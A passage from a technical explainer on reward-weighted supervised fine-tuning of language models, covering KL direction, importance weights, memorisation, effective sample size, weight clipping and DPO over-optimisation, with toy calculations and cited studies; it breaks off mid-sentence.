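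*TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, states the reason formally. The forward divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for any response in the target approaches zero. In the reverse divergence, a response that the model never gives contributes nothing, however common it is in the target. Researchers call the forward divergence mode-covering and the reverse mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), mode-covering leads to a less precise fit, with noticeable probability on low-reward responses. In the example, the evenly spread model gives the bad answer a third of the time. The 2025 paper trains with a family of divergences between the forward and reverse ones, so that developers can choose a compromise.

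The labels given to forward and reverse KL can mislead. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of two by reverse KL, and the result could straddle both peaks and put probability in the valley between them. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that no response's probability is off by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and it holds for KL in either direction, although *TMPO* credits only forward KL with this guarantee. A reverse KL of 0.02 also limits the error to 0.1. Forward KL protects variety better than reverse KL only while the fit is still poor.

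SFT trains the model to cover every mode of the target distribution, but the target may omit things the model used to know. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates how SFT can therefore forget more than reinforcement learning, although one might expect it to forget less because it covers every mode. In the illustration, SFT stretches the model towards the new data and takes probability away from its old knowledge. Reinforcement learning moves a part of the distribution that the model already samples and leaves the rest in place.

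### Data from people or from another model

The derivation from RLHF assumes that responses are sampled from the reference model. Du and colleagues make this assumption but train on existing preference datasets, one of which, UltraFeedback, contains responses from several models. When responses come from other sources with distribution $d$, exponential weights train the model toward $d\cdot\exp(r/\beta)$, whereas the RLHF optimum is $p_{\text{ref}}\cdot\exp(r/\beta)$.

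Suppose two responses are equally good and the reference model gives them equally often, but one makes up 90% of the dataset and the other 10%. The optimal RLHF policy gives them equally often, while weighted SFT teaches the model to reproduce the 90/10 split. In weighted SFT, the temperature $\beta$ controls how far the target is from the dataset, and nothing in the loss keeps the model near the reference model. A high $\beta$ therefore makes the model closely imitate whoever wrote the data, whereas in RLHF it keeps the model close to the reference model. Imitation is an advantage if the writers were better than the reference model, but it is a different safeguard from the KL penalty.

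To recover the RLHF target, each weight would have to be

$$w(x,y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{d(y\mid x)}\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In the example, the ratio in front is 5/9 for the common response and 5 for the rare one, which restores the even split. But nobody can calculate the probability that a human writer would produce a given response, and the probabilities of a commercial model are often unavailable. Qin and Springenberg, who were using a related method, had no access to the probabilities of Google's Gemini Flash, which had generated their training responses. They used the probabilities of the model they were about to train instead.

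He and colleagues avoid the difficulty by generating new responses from the current model $p_t$ in every round, so that they can calculate both probabilities. Their target is tied partly to the original model $p_0$ and partly to the current one, with a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 setting the balance:

$$p^*\propto p_0^{\,\alpha}\,p_t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\exp(A/\beta),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline. Dividing by the sampling distribution $p_t$ gives the weight $(p_0/p_t)^{\alpha}\exp(A/\beta)$. If the current model gives a response four times as often as the original did, the first factor is 1/4 at $\alpha=1$ and 1/2 at $\alpha=0.5$. A response that has become common through earlier training therefore needs a higher reward to keep its share.

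Direct exponential reweighting can fail even when the samples come from the right model. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, calls it "usually an untenable strategy". The weights vary so widely that the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative, becomes too small and the model collapses. The paper's own method moves towards the target in small steps.

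### When weighting broadens the target

Suppose a stock answer makes up 80% of the responses to a prompt, and two thoughtful answers make up 10% each. The entropy is 0.64 nats. If each thoughtful answer has four times the weight of the stock answer, the weighted shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, and the entropy rises to 1.04. If the stock answer has four times the weight of each thoughtful answer, the shares become about 94%, 3% and 3%, and the entropy falls to 0.26. Both cases use the same data and the same ratio of larger to smaller weight.

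For exponential weights there is an exact rule. Let $t=1/\beta$, so that $t=0$ means no weighting, and let $q_t\propto d\cdot\exp(t\,r)$. Then

$$\frac{dH(q_t)}{dt}=-\mathrm{Cov}_{q_t}\big(r,\log q_t\big).$$

Entropy rises when reward is negatively correlated with log-probability, meaning that better responses tend to be rarer, and falls when better responses tend to be more common.

The correlation can change sign as $\beta$ falls. Suppose the reward favours only one of the two thoughtful answers, giving it a lead of about 2.1 points over the other responses. At $\beta=1$, that answer gets eight times the weight of the others. It then matches the stock answer at 47% of the target, and the entropy rises to 0.88. At $\beta=0.3$, the same lead gives it about a thousand times the weight. It then makes up 99% of the target, and the entropy falls to 0.05. Weighting that corrects an overused answer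 at one temperature can therefore create a new overused answer at a lower one.

Human preferences probably favour a narrower range of answers. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, who found that annotators tend to prefer responses that are already likely under the base model, even when the responses are matched for correctness. A reward model that captured these preferences perfectly would still favour conventional answers, and collecting more preference data would not remove the bias. A developer who wants reward weights to counter stock answers therefore needs a reward that gives them low scores, and has to check that it does.

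### Filtered SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

The argument so far treats $q$ as the thing to be learned. Qin and Springenberg start from expected reward and ask how good a substitute SFT is for maximising it. Suppose the reference model generated the data, and let $R$ be a reward that is never negative. They rewrite the expected reward as an average over the reference model's responses, then apply the inequality $u\ge 1+\log u$ to the ratio $u=p/p_{\text{ref}}$:

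$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}R\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[R\Big(1+\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\Big)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[R\log p]+\text{constant}.$$

The last expectation is the reward-weighted SFT loss with its sign reversed. If $R$ is always 0 or 1, this loss is the same as the loss for SFT on filtered data. Minimising either loss therefore maximises a lower bound on expected reward. The bound is exact when the model equals the reference model and loosens as the two diverge. It applies to the average reward on the prompts used in the loss and does not limit the gap in reward between training prompts and new ones.

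Their toy example is a choice between two levers. The right lever always pays 1, and the left pays 1 half the time and otherwise 0. A reference policy that picks at random earns 0.75 on average. Filtering its record for successes leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls, so SFT learns to pull left a third of the time and right two thirds. The average reward is then

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac23\cdot 1=\tfrac56,$$

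which is better than the reference policy but short of the 1 that always pulling right would earn.

SFT stops short of always pulling right because it maximizes the bound rather than the true reward. For the random policy, both are 0.75. The SFT policy has a bound of about 0.79 and a true reward of 0.83. The policy that always pulls right has a true reward of 1, but its bound is minus infinity because the filtered data contain successful left pulls and the policy gives them zero probability.

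Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with an auxiliary distribution $a$, which they are free to choose:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[R]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{a}{p_{\text{ref}}}\,R\,\Big(1+\log\frac{p}{a}\Big)\right].$$

The two sides are equal when $a=p$. The extra weight $a/p_{\text{ref}}$, known as an importance weight, is a ratio of model probabilities and is separate from the reward. In the derivation, sampling by quality grade replaces the 0-or-1 reward with a different one, so the two bounds apply to different objectives, although the paper's introduction also presents this sampling as a way to tighten the bound.

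If we let the policy converge fully in each round and set $a$ equal to it before the next, the odds of pulling the right lever over the left are 2 to 1 after the first round, 4 to 1 after the second, 8 to 1 after the third and 1,024 to 1 after the tenth. The experiment in the paper also ends with a policy that always pulls right. Qin and Springenberg say that importance weighting recovers information from the discarded failures. That information comes from $p_{\text{ref}}$, which shows that the reference policy tried both levers equally often even though the left one supplied only a third of the successes.

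Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that the policy has collapsed onto one action, in this case the correct one. It would also collapse onto the right lever if that lever paid out 51% of the time and the left 50%, because the odds of choosing the right lever would grow by 2% a round. The policy that maximizes expected reward gives a single answer, which is the problem Korbak and colleagues warn about, and a tighter bound brings SFT closer to that policy. To limit this, Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth the importance weights so that $a$ stays near the reference model. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) find the same trade-off in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Its weights give a tighter bound than SFT, but they concentrate on responses that are already probable under the model, so training relies on a shrinking part of the data. Zhu, Su and colleagues therefore add a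 KL penalty to the weighted loss.

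## Reward weights when the data are few and the model can memorise them

The weighted loss trains a model towards the reweighted distribution, but a training set contains only a finite sample of it, often with one response per prompt. A model that can memorise the sample may end up behaving the same way regardless of the weights.

### The argument for less overfitting

Reward weighting might protect against overfitting. Some training responses are wrong or odd in ways that nothing in the prompt predicts, so the model can match them only by memorising them. If these responses get low rewards, their small weights shrink their gradients, and the model fits them less.

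The premise about poor examples holds for some data. *DataFlex* (2026) cites earlier methods for training classifiers that compare examples' gradients with those of held-out data and give noisy or mislabelled examples less weight. But a low reward does not identify the examples that a model has to memorise. If half the responses in a dataset are too brief, the model can learn brevity as a general habit, and giving those responses a small weight improves the target without reducing overfitting. In the example of the four stock refusals, every sentence should get the same reward, so the weights are equal and the model memorises the random pairing as before.

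A model may also learn the most from unusual responses. *DataFlex* cites two language-model studies that gave more weight to hard or high-loss examples, and these report better generalisation and faster convergence. According to *InfoSFT*, a model has to learn some expert tokens to which it assigns low probability, but fitting them can make it lose abilities it already had. Hou and colleagues' models did better with 98,000 wrong answers in the training data than without them.

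The premise about gradients is true at the start of training but becomes less true as training goes on. Suppose a model has a separate parameter $z$ for each prompt, and gives that prompt's training response a probability of $p=\sigma(z)$. The slope of the weighted loss is then $-w(1-p)$, so the pull on each response depends on its weight and on how far the response still is from probability one. Take three responses with weights 3, 1 and 0.1, all starting at even odds:

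| Weight | Pull at the start | Probability when the top response reaches 99% | Pull at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 99% | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 97% | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 76% | 0.024 |

The pulls begin in the ratio 30 to 10 to 1 and become nearly equal, because the model has little left to learn from the response with the largest weight. After ten times as many steps, the response with weight 0.1 also reaches 97%. The model memorises all three responses, and the weights determine only when it memorises each one.

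### Where the weighted loss is lowest

The same result follows without any assumption about the path of training. With one response to each of $n$ prompts, the weighted loss is

$$L_w=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

No term in the sum can be negative, and a term with a positive weight is zero only if its response has probability one. If the prompts all differ and the model can fit each of them separately, it can bring the sum as close to zero as we like by moving every positively weighted response towards probability one, whatever the sizes of the weights. In the reweighted distribution, a prompt's only response has its weight divided by itself, so its share is always 100%.

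A weight of exactly zero removes a response from the loss. Filtering out a bad response can therefore stop a model from memorising it, whereas a weight of 0.01 only delays memorisation. But filtering also leaves fewer responses, and the model can memorise those.

When the data contain several responses to the same prompt, the model cannot give all of them probability one. The loss is lowest at the reweighted distribution, where each response's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights, so weights of 3 and 1 still give 75% and 25%, however long training lasts. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, proves the corresponding result for single tokens without weights. When the same context appears with different continuations, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of those continuations.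 In his example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might be followed by "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". Reward weights in effect change these frequencies.

For whole responses, this protection is narrower than the 75/25 split suggests. Two responses to one prompt share a context only until their first differing token, where weights of 3 and 1 set the odds. After that, each context has only one continuation in the data, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the rest of the response word for word. A model trained to that point has memorised both responses, and the weights affect only how often it produces each one.

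*Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with $k$ parameters and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens can match arbitrary next-token distributions for at most $k/(\omega-1)$ contexts. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 70,000 contexts, or 350 responses of 200 tokens each. Memorising responses is much easier, because the model only has to favour one token in each context and real text is far from arbitrary.

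Developers sometimes train a model for long enough that it memorises its training data. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training repeatedly on the same worked reasoning keeps improving a model until it predicts nearly every token of its training responses correctly. Large SFT runs often use fewer epochs. The same paper lists two for the Olmo 3 models, on more than 2 million examples, and two or three for DeepSeek-R1.

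### What happens to class weights over many epochs

The derivation doesn't determine how a model behaves on new prompts. Many parameter settings can fit the same training data, and weighted and unweighted training could still arrive at different ones. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with image classifiers. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, weighting the losses on the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and measured what fraction of new pictures it classified as dogs.

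Early in training, the weights had a large effect on that fraction. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 epochs most of the weight ratios gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. The networks also tended to agree about individual pictures. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test picture the same label, while networks trained with the same weights from different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The comparison slightly overstates the agreement among the differently weighted models, because each of their labels was a majority vote over nine runs. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect of the weights, since the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

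Byrd and Lipton repeated the test on text with BERT, an early language model, which they fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights faded again, but with the more extreme weights the results took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs on such a task. In general, the models began to converge only long after they had reached perfect accuracy on the training data.

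Unlike weighting, removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton trained on fewer pictures of one class, the network assigned more new pictures to the other class, and weights chosen to offset the imbalance failed to correct this. Developers commonly treat weighting and resampling as interchangeable, as *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) notes for language-model training, and the two are equivalent in expectation when resampling only changes how often the model sees each example. But deleting pictures removes information about where the boundary between the classes should lie, and no weight on the remaining pictures can restore it. This is another way in which filtering differs from using small positive weights in reward-weighted SFT.

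### Why the weights fade

Later theory explains the result for simple models. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, studied linear classifiers on separable data, which a straight boundary can divide without errors. Gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the largest margin, which lies furthest from the nearest examples on either side. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. The weights do affect how fast gradient descent converges, though convergence is slow in any case. The bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. Convergence is fastest when the examples nearest the boundary have the largest weights, which is the opposite of giving difficult examples less weight. If no straight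 boundary can separate the data, the weights do affect the final solution.

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the result to weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, here means unweighted training.) In a linear model with squared loss, each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the model has more parameters than there are examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the data. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore reaches the same solution, which depends only on the data and the starting point. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. The proof that training reaches zero error assumes that every weight stays above some positive minimum, which excludes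 filtering.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the shape of the loss instead of the number of parameters. Cross-entropy, the loss that SFT uses, falls off exponentially once a classifier gets an example right. Near zero, a weighted example with margin $m$ has a loss of about

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

Multiplying the loss by 256 has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin $m$. The margins grow without limit during training, so a fixed shift of 5.5 stops mattering. If the loss falls off as $1/m$ instead, the weight divides the margin by 256, which matters however large the margin becomes. Wang and colleagues show that such losses preserve the effect of the weights in linear classifiers. In their experiments with neural networks, their loss gave up to 9% better test accuracy than weighted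 cross-entropy.

Weights can still change the order in which a model learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, it had learned all three distinctions about equally well by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same result with or without the weights.

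### Rewards on recorded choices

A training example with a low class weight normally still has a correct label, whereas a response with a low reward may be one that the model should not give. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) studies a problem closer to reward-weighted SFT, the contextual bandit, in which a system sees a situation, chooses one action and learns the reward for that action only. The data record these choices, much as an SFT dataset may record one scored response per prompt.

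One way to learn from such data is to maximise the probability of each recorded action, multiplied by its reward and divided by the probability that the original system chose it. If the rewards are positive and the model can fit every situation separately, it maximises this objective by giving each recorded action probability one, so it copies the original system's choices, including its mistakes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the objective action-unstable because recording a different action in the same situation would have changed which action the model learns. SFT uses log-probabilities instead of probabilities, but the optimum is the same when each situation has one recorded action with a positive weight.

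Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 0.5, and each appears in half the data. A model that copies the data gets an average reward of 0.75, no more than the system that produced the data, even though the better action had twice the weight. This is 0.25 below the best possible reward in the training situations, which matches the paper's lower bound on that loss.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten categories. For each picture, the data recorded one label and its reward. One version gave a correct label 1.1 and a wrong one 0.1, and the other gave 0.9 and −0.1. Subtracting 0.2 keeps the gap between right and wrong the same, but the negative reward trains the model away from wrong labels. When the recorded labels were random, the version with only positive rewards lost the most from having just one label per picture, even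 though correct labels had eleven times the weight of wrong ones. A third method, which predicted the reward for every label and chose the highest, lost the least. The proof that the damage extends to new situations covers only a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the most similar training example. The researchers conjecture that the same holds for neural networks, and their experiments support this.

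The same problem can arise in text generation. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) shows that a reward-weighted objective on recorded translations is highest when every translation with a positive reward has probability one, even if the reward is low. One remedy is to divide the objective by the total probability the model gives to the recorded translations, so that making a poor translation more likely lowers the objective. But the model can then maximise it by giving a little probability to a single translation with the highest reward and none to those with lower rewards. Early stopping can prevent this, but it cannot control where the probability taken from the lower-reward translations goes, and some of it may go to translations worse than the recorded ones.

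In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) added a predictor of the reward for translations that were not in the logged data. They tested older, linear translation systems on German talks. Dividing by the total probability improved the translations by 0.67 points of BLEU, which measures similarity to a human translation. Adding the predictor raised the gain to about 2 points, compared with 2.8 points for a system trained on suitable data.

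There is little direct evidence from current language models. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that with ordinary SFT, a model's chance of solving a problem in several attempts was no better after ten epochs than after three, but that it kept rising when the training was weighted. However, these weights came from the model's own confidence and shrank for each token as the model learned it. Fixed reward weights do not adjust in this way, so the result does not answer the objection. A direct test would fine-tune a language model on single responses with fixed reward weights for many epochs, then compare its performance on new prompts with that of a model trained without weights.

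### When weights keep their effect

Most SFT runs stop long before the effect of the weights would disappear. In the table of pulls, the response with weight 0.1 had reached only 76% when the best one had reached 99%, so a model stopped there would fit the poor response less closely. This is the best reply to the memorisation objection, and Byrd and Lipton's own results with BERT support it. But early stopping also limits memorisation without any weights, and Zhai and colleagues cite studies of classifiers on realistic data in which weighting methods brought no significant improvement even with early stopping.

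Explicit regularisation can make the effect of the weights permanent. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of this effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of it, though they could not say exactly why. They were uneasy about this remedy because the effect of a weight then depends on a penalty that developers set for other reasons.

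Suppose the earlier model with one parameter per prompt has an added penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}z^2$. At $\mu=0.001$, responses with weights 3 and 1 end at probabilities of 99.8% and 99.5%. At $\mu=0.1$, they end at 92% and 84%. The weights make a visible difference only when the penalty stops the model from fitting either response closely. Similarly, Zhai and colleagues prove that if a penalised wide network still gets its training error below a small $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unweighted, unpenalised training by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A KL penalty towards the reference model can also keep the model from memorising.

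Limited capacity works for a similar reason. If a model cannot treat two prompts differently, it learns a mix of their responses, and the weights determine the mix, as they do with two responses to one prompt. Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which freeze the original parameters and train a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that adapters reduce memorisation.

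The number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to this, though. The same survey reports the highest risk of memorisation when developers train only the model's output layer. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), training only the last few layers of an 8-billion-parameter model delayed overfitting but eventually made it worse. An adapter can also have more than enough capacity to memorise a few thousand short responses. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), by contrast, studies loss weights for a final layer too small to fit all the data used to retrain it. It cites earlier work that found weights affect large models less than small ones.

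Collecting several responses to each prompt avoids most of these conditions, because the weights still influence which of those responses the model favours even when it fits the data perfectly. That preference may or may not carry over to new prompts.

### Effective sample size

Early stopping and regularisation keep the weights effective, but unequal weights then have a cost of their own. If a few examples account for most of the total weight, the model is in effect learning from a smaller dataset. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

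$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If each example has independent noise with variance $s^2$, the weighted average has variance $s^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the same as an average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ equally weighted examples. When all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}=n$, and when one example has nearly all the weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1. For equally common responses to a single prompt, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the effective number of answers in the reweighted distribution.

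Four responses with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 and weights of $\exp(r/\beta)$ give the following:

| Temperature β | Share of total weight on the best response | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 3.1 |
| 1 | 64% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 1.3 |

A dataset of 10,000 responses with these four rewards in equal numbers would have an effective size of about 7,800 equally weighted examples at β = 2 and 3,300 at β = 0.5. Real rewards can have longer tails. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the effective size of a large dataset is $\exp(-1/\beta^2)$ times its actual size, which is 37% at β = 1 and under 2% at β = 0.5.

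Strong weighting can increase overfitting because it makes training rely on fewer examples. Suppose 10 responses out of 1,000 have weight 100 and the rest have weight 1. The effective sample size is then 39, and the 10 responses supply about half the total weight. If they all open with the same phrase, training weights that phrase as if about half the dataset used it. The model also memorises those 10 responses first, because they contribute the largest gradients. Reward weighting reduces overfitting only if the benefit of downweighting poor examples exceeds the harm of relying on fewer good ones, which becomes less likely as the dataset shrinks or β falls.

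Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that varied weights cause a separate problem from memorisation. They make the results depend heavily on which examples happen to be in the data, whereas memorisation removes the weights' effect once the model fits each example perfectly. A long training run could have both problems, with the model relying on a few examples in the early epochs and memorising the rest later.

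### Clipping and normalising weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum, as Peng and colleagues did to stop exploding gradients. If the developers clip the weights of 100 at 10, the effective sample size rises from 39 to 597, and the 10 responses that had those weights supply 9% of the total weight instead of half.

Clipping the weights changes the target distribution. For the four responses at β = 0.5, subtracting the average reward before taking exponentials gives weights of about 0.05, 0.37, 2.7 and 20. Clipping these at 5 raises the effective sample size from 1.3 to 2.0 but lowers the average reward under the target from 3.84 to 3.56. All responses with weights above the limit are then weighted equally, so training no longer distinguishes the best from the very good. This may be an advantage if the highest scores are partly errors.

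Normalising divides the weights by their sum, usually within a batch. This limits how much the size of the training steps varies. A batch with weights of 100, 1, 1 and 1 has a total weight almost 26 times that of a batch with four weights of 1, and can change the parameters much more in one step. After normalisation, both batches have a total weight of 1. The effective sample size stays the same, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change it.

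Normalising within a small batch also removes information about how good the responses are overall, so four bad responses can get the same weights as four excellent ones. In a batch of one, the weight is always 1, so the reward has no effect. Larger batches reduce this problem, and so does dividing by the average weight over the whole dataset, though a fixed divisor no longer evens out the size of the training steps. Neither clipping nor normalising prevents memorisation, because the weights stay positive and a model trained for long enough can still fit every response.

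## Positive weights, negative weights and stable training

Du and colleagues also favor reward-weighted SFT because its weights are never negative. Methods that learn from pairs of responses also push the model away from the rejected response, which amounts to giving that response a negative weight. Du and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable. Their argument holds for one kind of loss, but Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), their main comparison, uses a different kind.

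### How DPO works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the formula that gives the reward in terms of the RLHF optimum $p^*$ and the reference model. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term in $Z$ cancels, and the language model's own probabilities can stand in for a reward model. Let $y_w$ be the response the judge chose and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected, and write

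$$\Delta=\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)].$$

The margin $\Delta$ is zero at the start of training and grows as the model comes to favour the chosen response more than the reference model did. For one pair, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log p(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log p(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

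The DPO update is a weighted SFT update, with a positive weight on the chosen response and a negative weight of equal size on the rejected one. Both weights shrink in size as the margin $\Delta$ grows, from $0.5\beta$ at the start of training to $0.007\beta$ when $\beta\Delta=5$.

DPO generates no responses during training. The 2023 DPO paper reported results similar to or better than RLHF with almost no hyperparameter tuning. It left open how well the method generalises beyond its training data.

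### Why DPO keeps widening the margin

If judges disagree about a pair, DPO has a finite optimum. When a share $s$ of them prefers $y_w$, the loss is lowest when the margin $\Delta$ satisfies $\beta\Delta=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. As $s$ approaches 1, this optimal margin grows without limit. Most preference datasets record one judgement per pair, so the observed share is 100%, even where a second judge might have disagreed.

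Azar and colleagues (2023) identified this problem and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with $(\tau\Delta-\tfrac12)^2$. This loss rises again once the margin passes $1/(2\tau)$. With both constants at 0.1, the best margins are:

| Judges who prefer the chosen response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

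In the last row, changing $\beta$ does not change DPO's optimum, so $\beta$ no longer does its job of keeping the model near the reference model. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment on a simple choice between actions, in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

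Even with positive weights, SFT on one response per prompt has no finite optimum, and DPO has the same problem. SFT keeps pushing that response towards probability one, which takes probability away from responses outside the data. DPO instead constrains only the ratio between two responses, so both can become less likely while the margin between them grows.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a small example in which a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the model gives those two responses equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 1% each with 98% on the third response, which nobody judged. SFT on the two recorded responses has a loss of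 0.69 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, so it strongly favours keeping probability on responses that somebody has scored. Non-negative weights have an advantage here, but how much it helps depends on the quality of the recorded responses.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. Under DPO, IPO and a third method called SLiC, both sequences became less probable during training, and some unseen sequences gained a substantial share of the probability.

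### Over-optimisation in language models

In the same paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the same three losses and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak regularisation, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

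After a quarter of an epoch, a model has seen no pair more than once, so repeated exposure cannot explain the decline, which looks more like over-optimisation than memorisation. The usual training statistics were also of little use in predicting it. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses had almost no relation to its win rate. The probability of the chosen responses fell even while win rates were still improving.

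Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined those probabilities more closely in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, for up to one epoch using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models. Neither a higher likelihood for the chosen responses nor a wider gap between chosen and rejected ones reliably improved the results, and the best models had intermediate likelihoods and gaps. On one dataset, DPO and IPO runs with very wide gaps got worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly half an epoch.

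A somewhat lower likelihood went with more varied answers and, up to a point, higher win rates, while a higher likelihood went with better recall of facts on two question-answering tests. When training went too far, the models often became too random. Under the hinge loss, probability moved to tokens outside the ten most likely, which can make a model switch language in the middle of an answer. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy among the top ten tokens began to fall at about the same point as win rates, but variety across prompts kept rising. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the model giving irrelevant tokens more probability than those in the chosen responses. A method that prevents this excess randomness may still let the model collapse onto a few good answers, which is a different fault.

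Neither of these papers trained a model with reward-weighted SFT, so they document a weakness of DPO without showing that positive weights avoid it. Later work has looked for repairs that keep the rejected responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the DPO loss around $\Delta=0$ and find a squared term in $\Delta$. Its gradient matches that of a KL penalty if both responses come from the model in training. With a fixed dataset, the match fails as the model moves away from the reference model, and the squared term then favours responses outside the data. They therefore multiply each pair's loss by

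$$\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

with a limit on extreme values. If both responses have fallen to a tenth of their original probability, the pair counts for only a hundredth as much. Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimisation, especially when regularisation is weak. These weights are positive too, but they come from model probabilities, and the loss they multiply still pushes the rejected response down.

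Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe the problem as well known. They train several models on separate parts of the preference data and combine them using a worst-case rule that favours responses on which the models agree. For a simplified setting in which a table stores each response's probability, they prove that the data need to cover only one good policy well, whereas the guarantees for DPO require good coverage of every policy.

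### When the loss has no lower limit

The argument about negative weights is easiest to see in the toy model with two answers, where $p=\sigma(z)$ is the probability of A. With weights of 3 on A and 1 on B, training stopped at $p=3/4$. Change B's weight to −1 and the loss becomes

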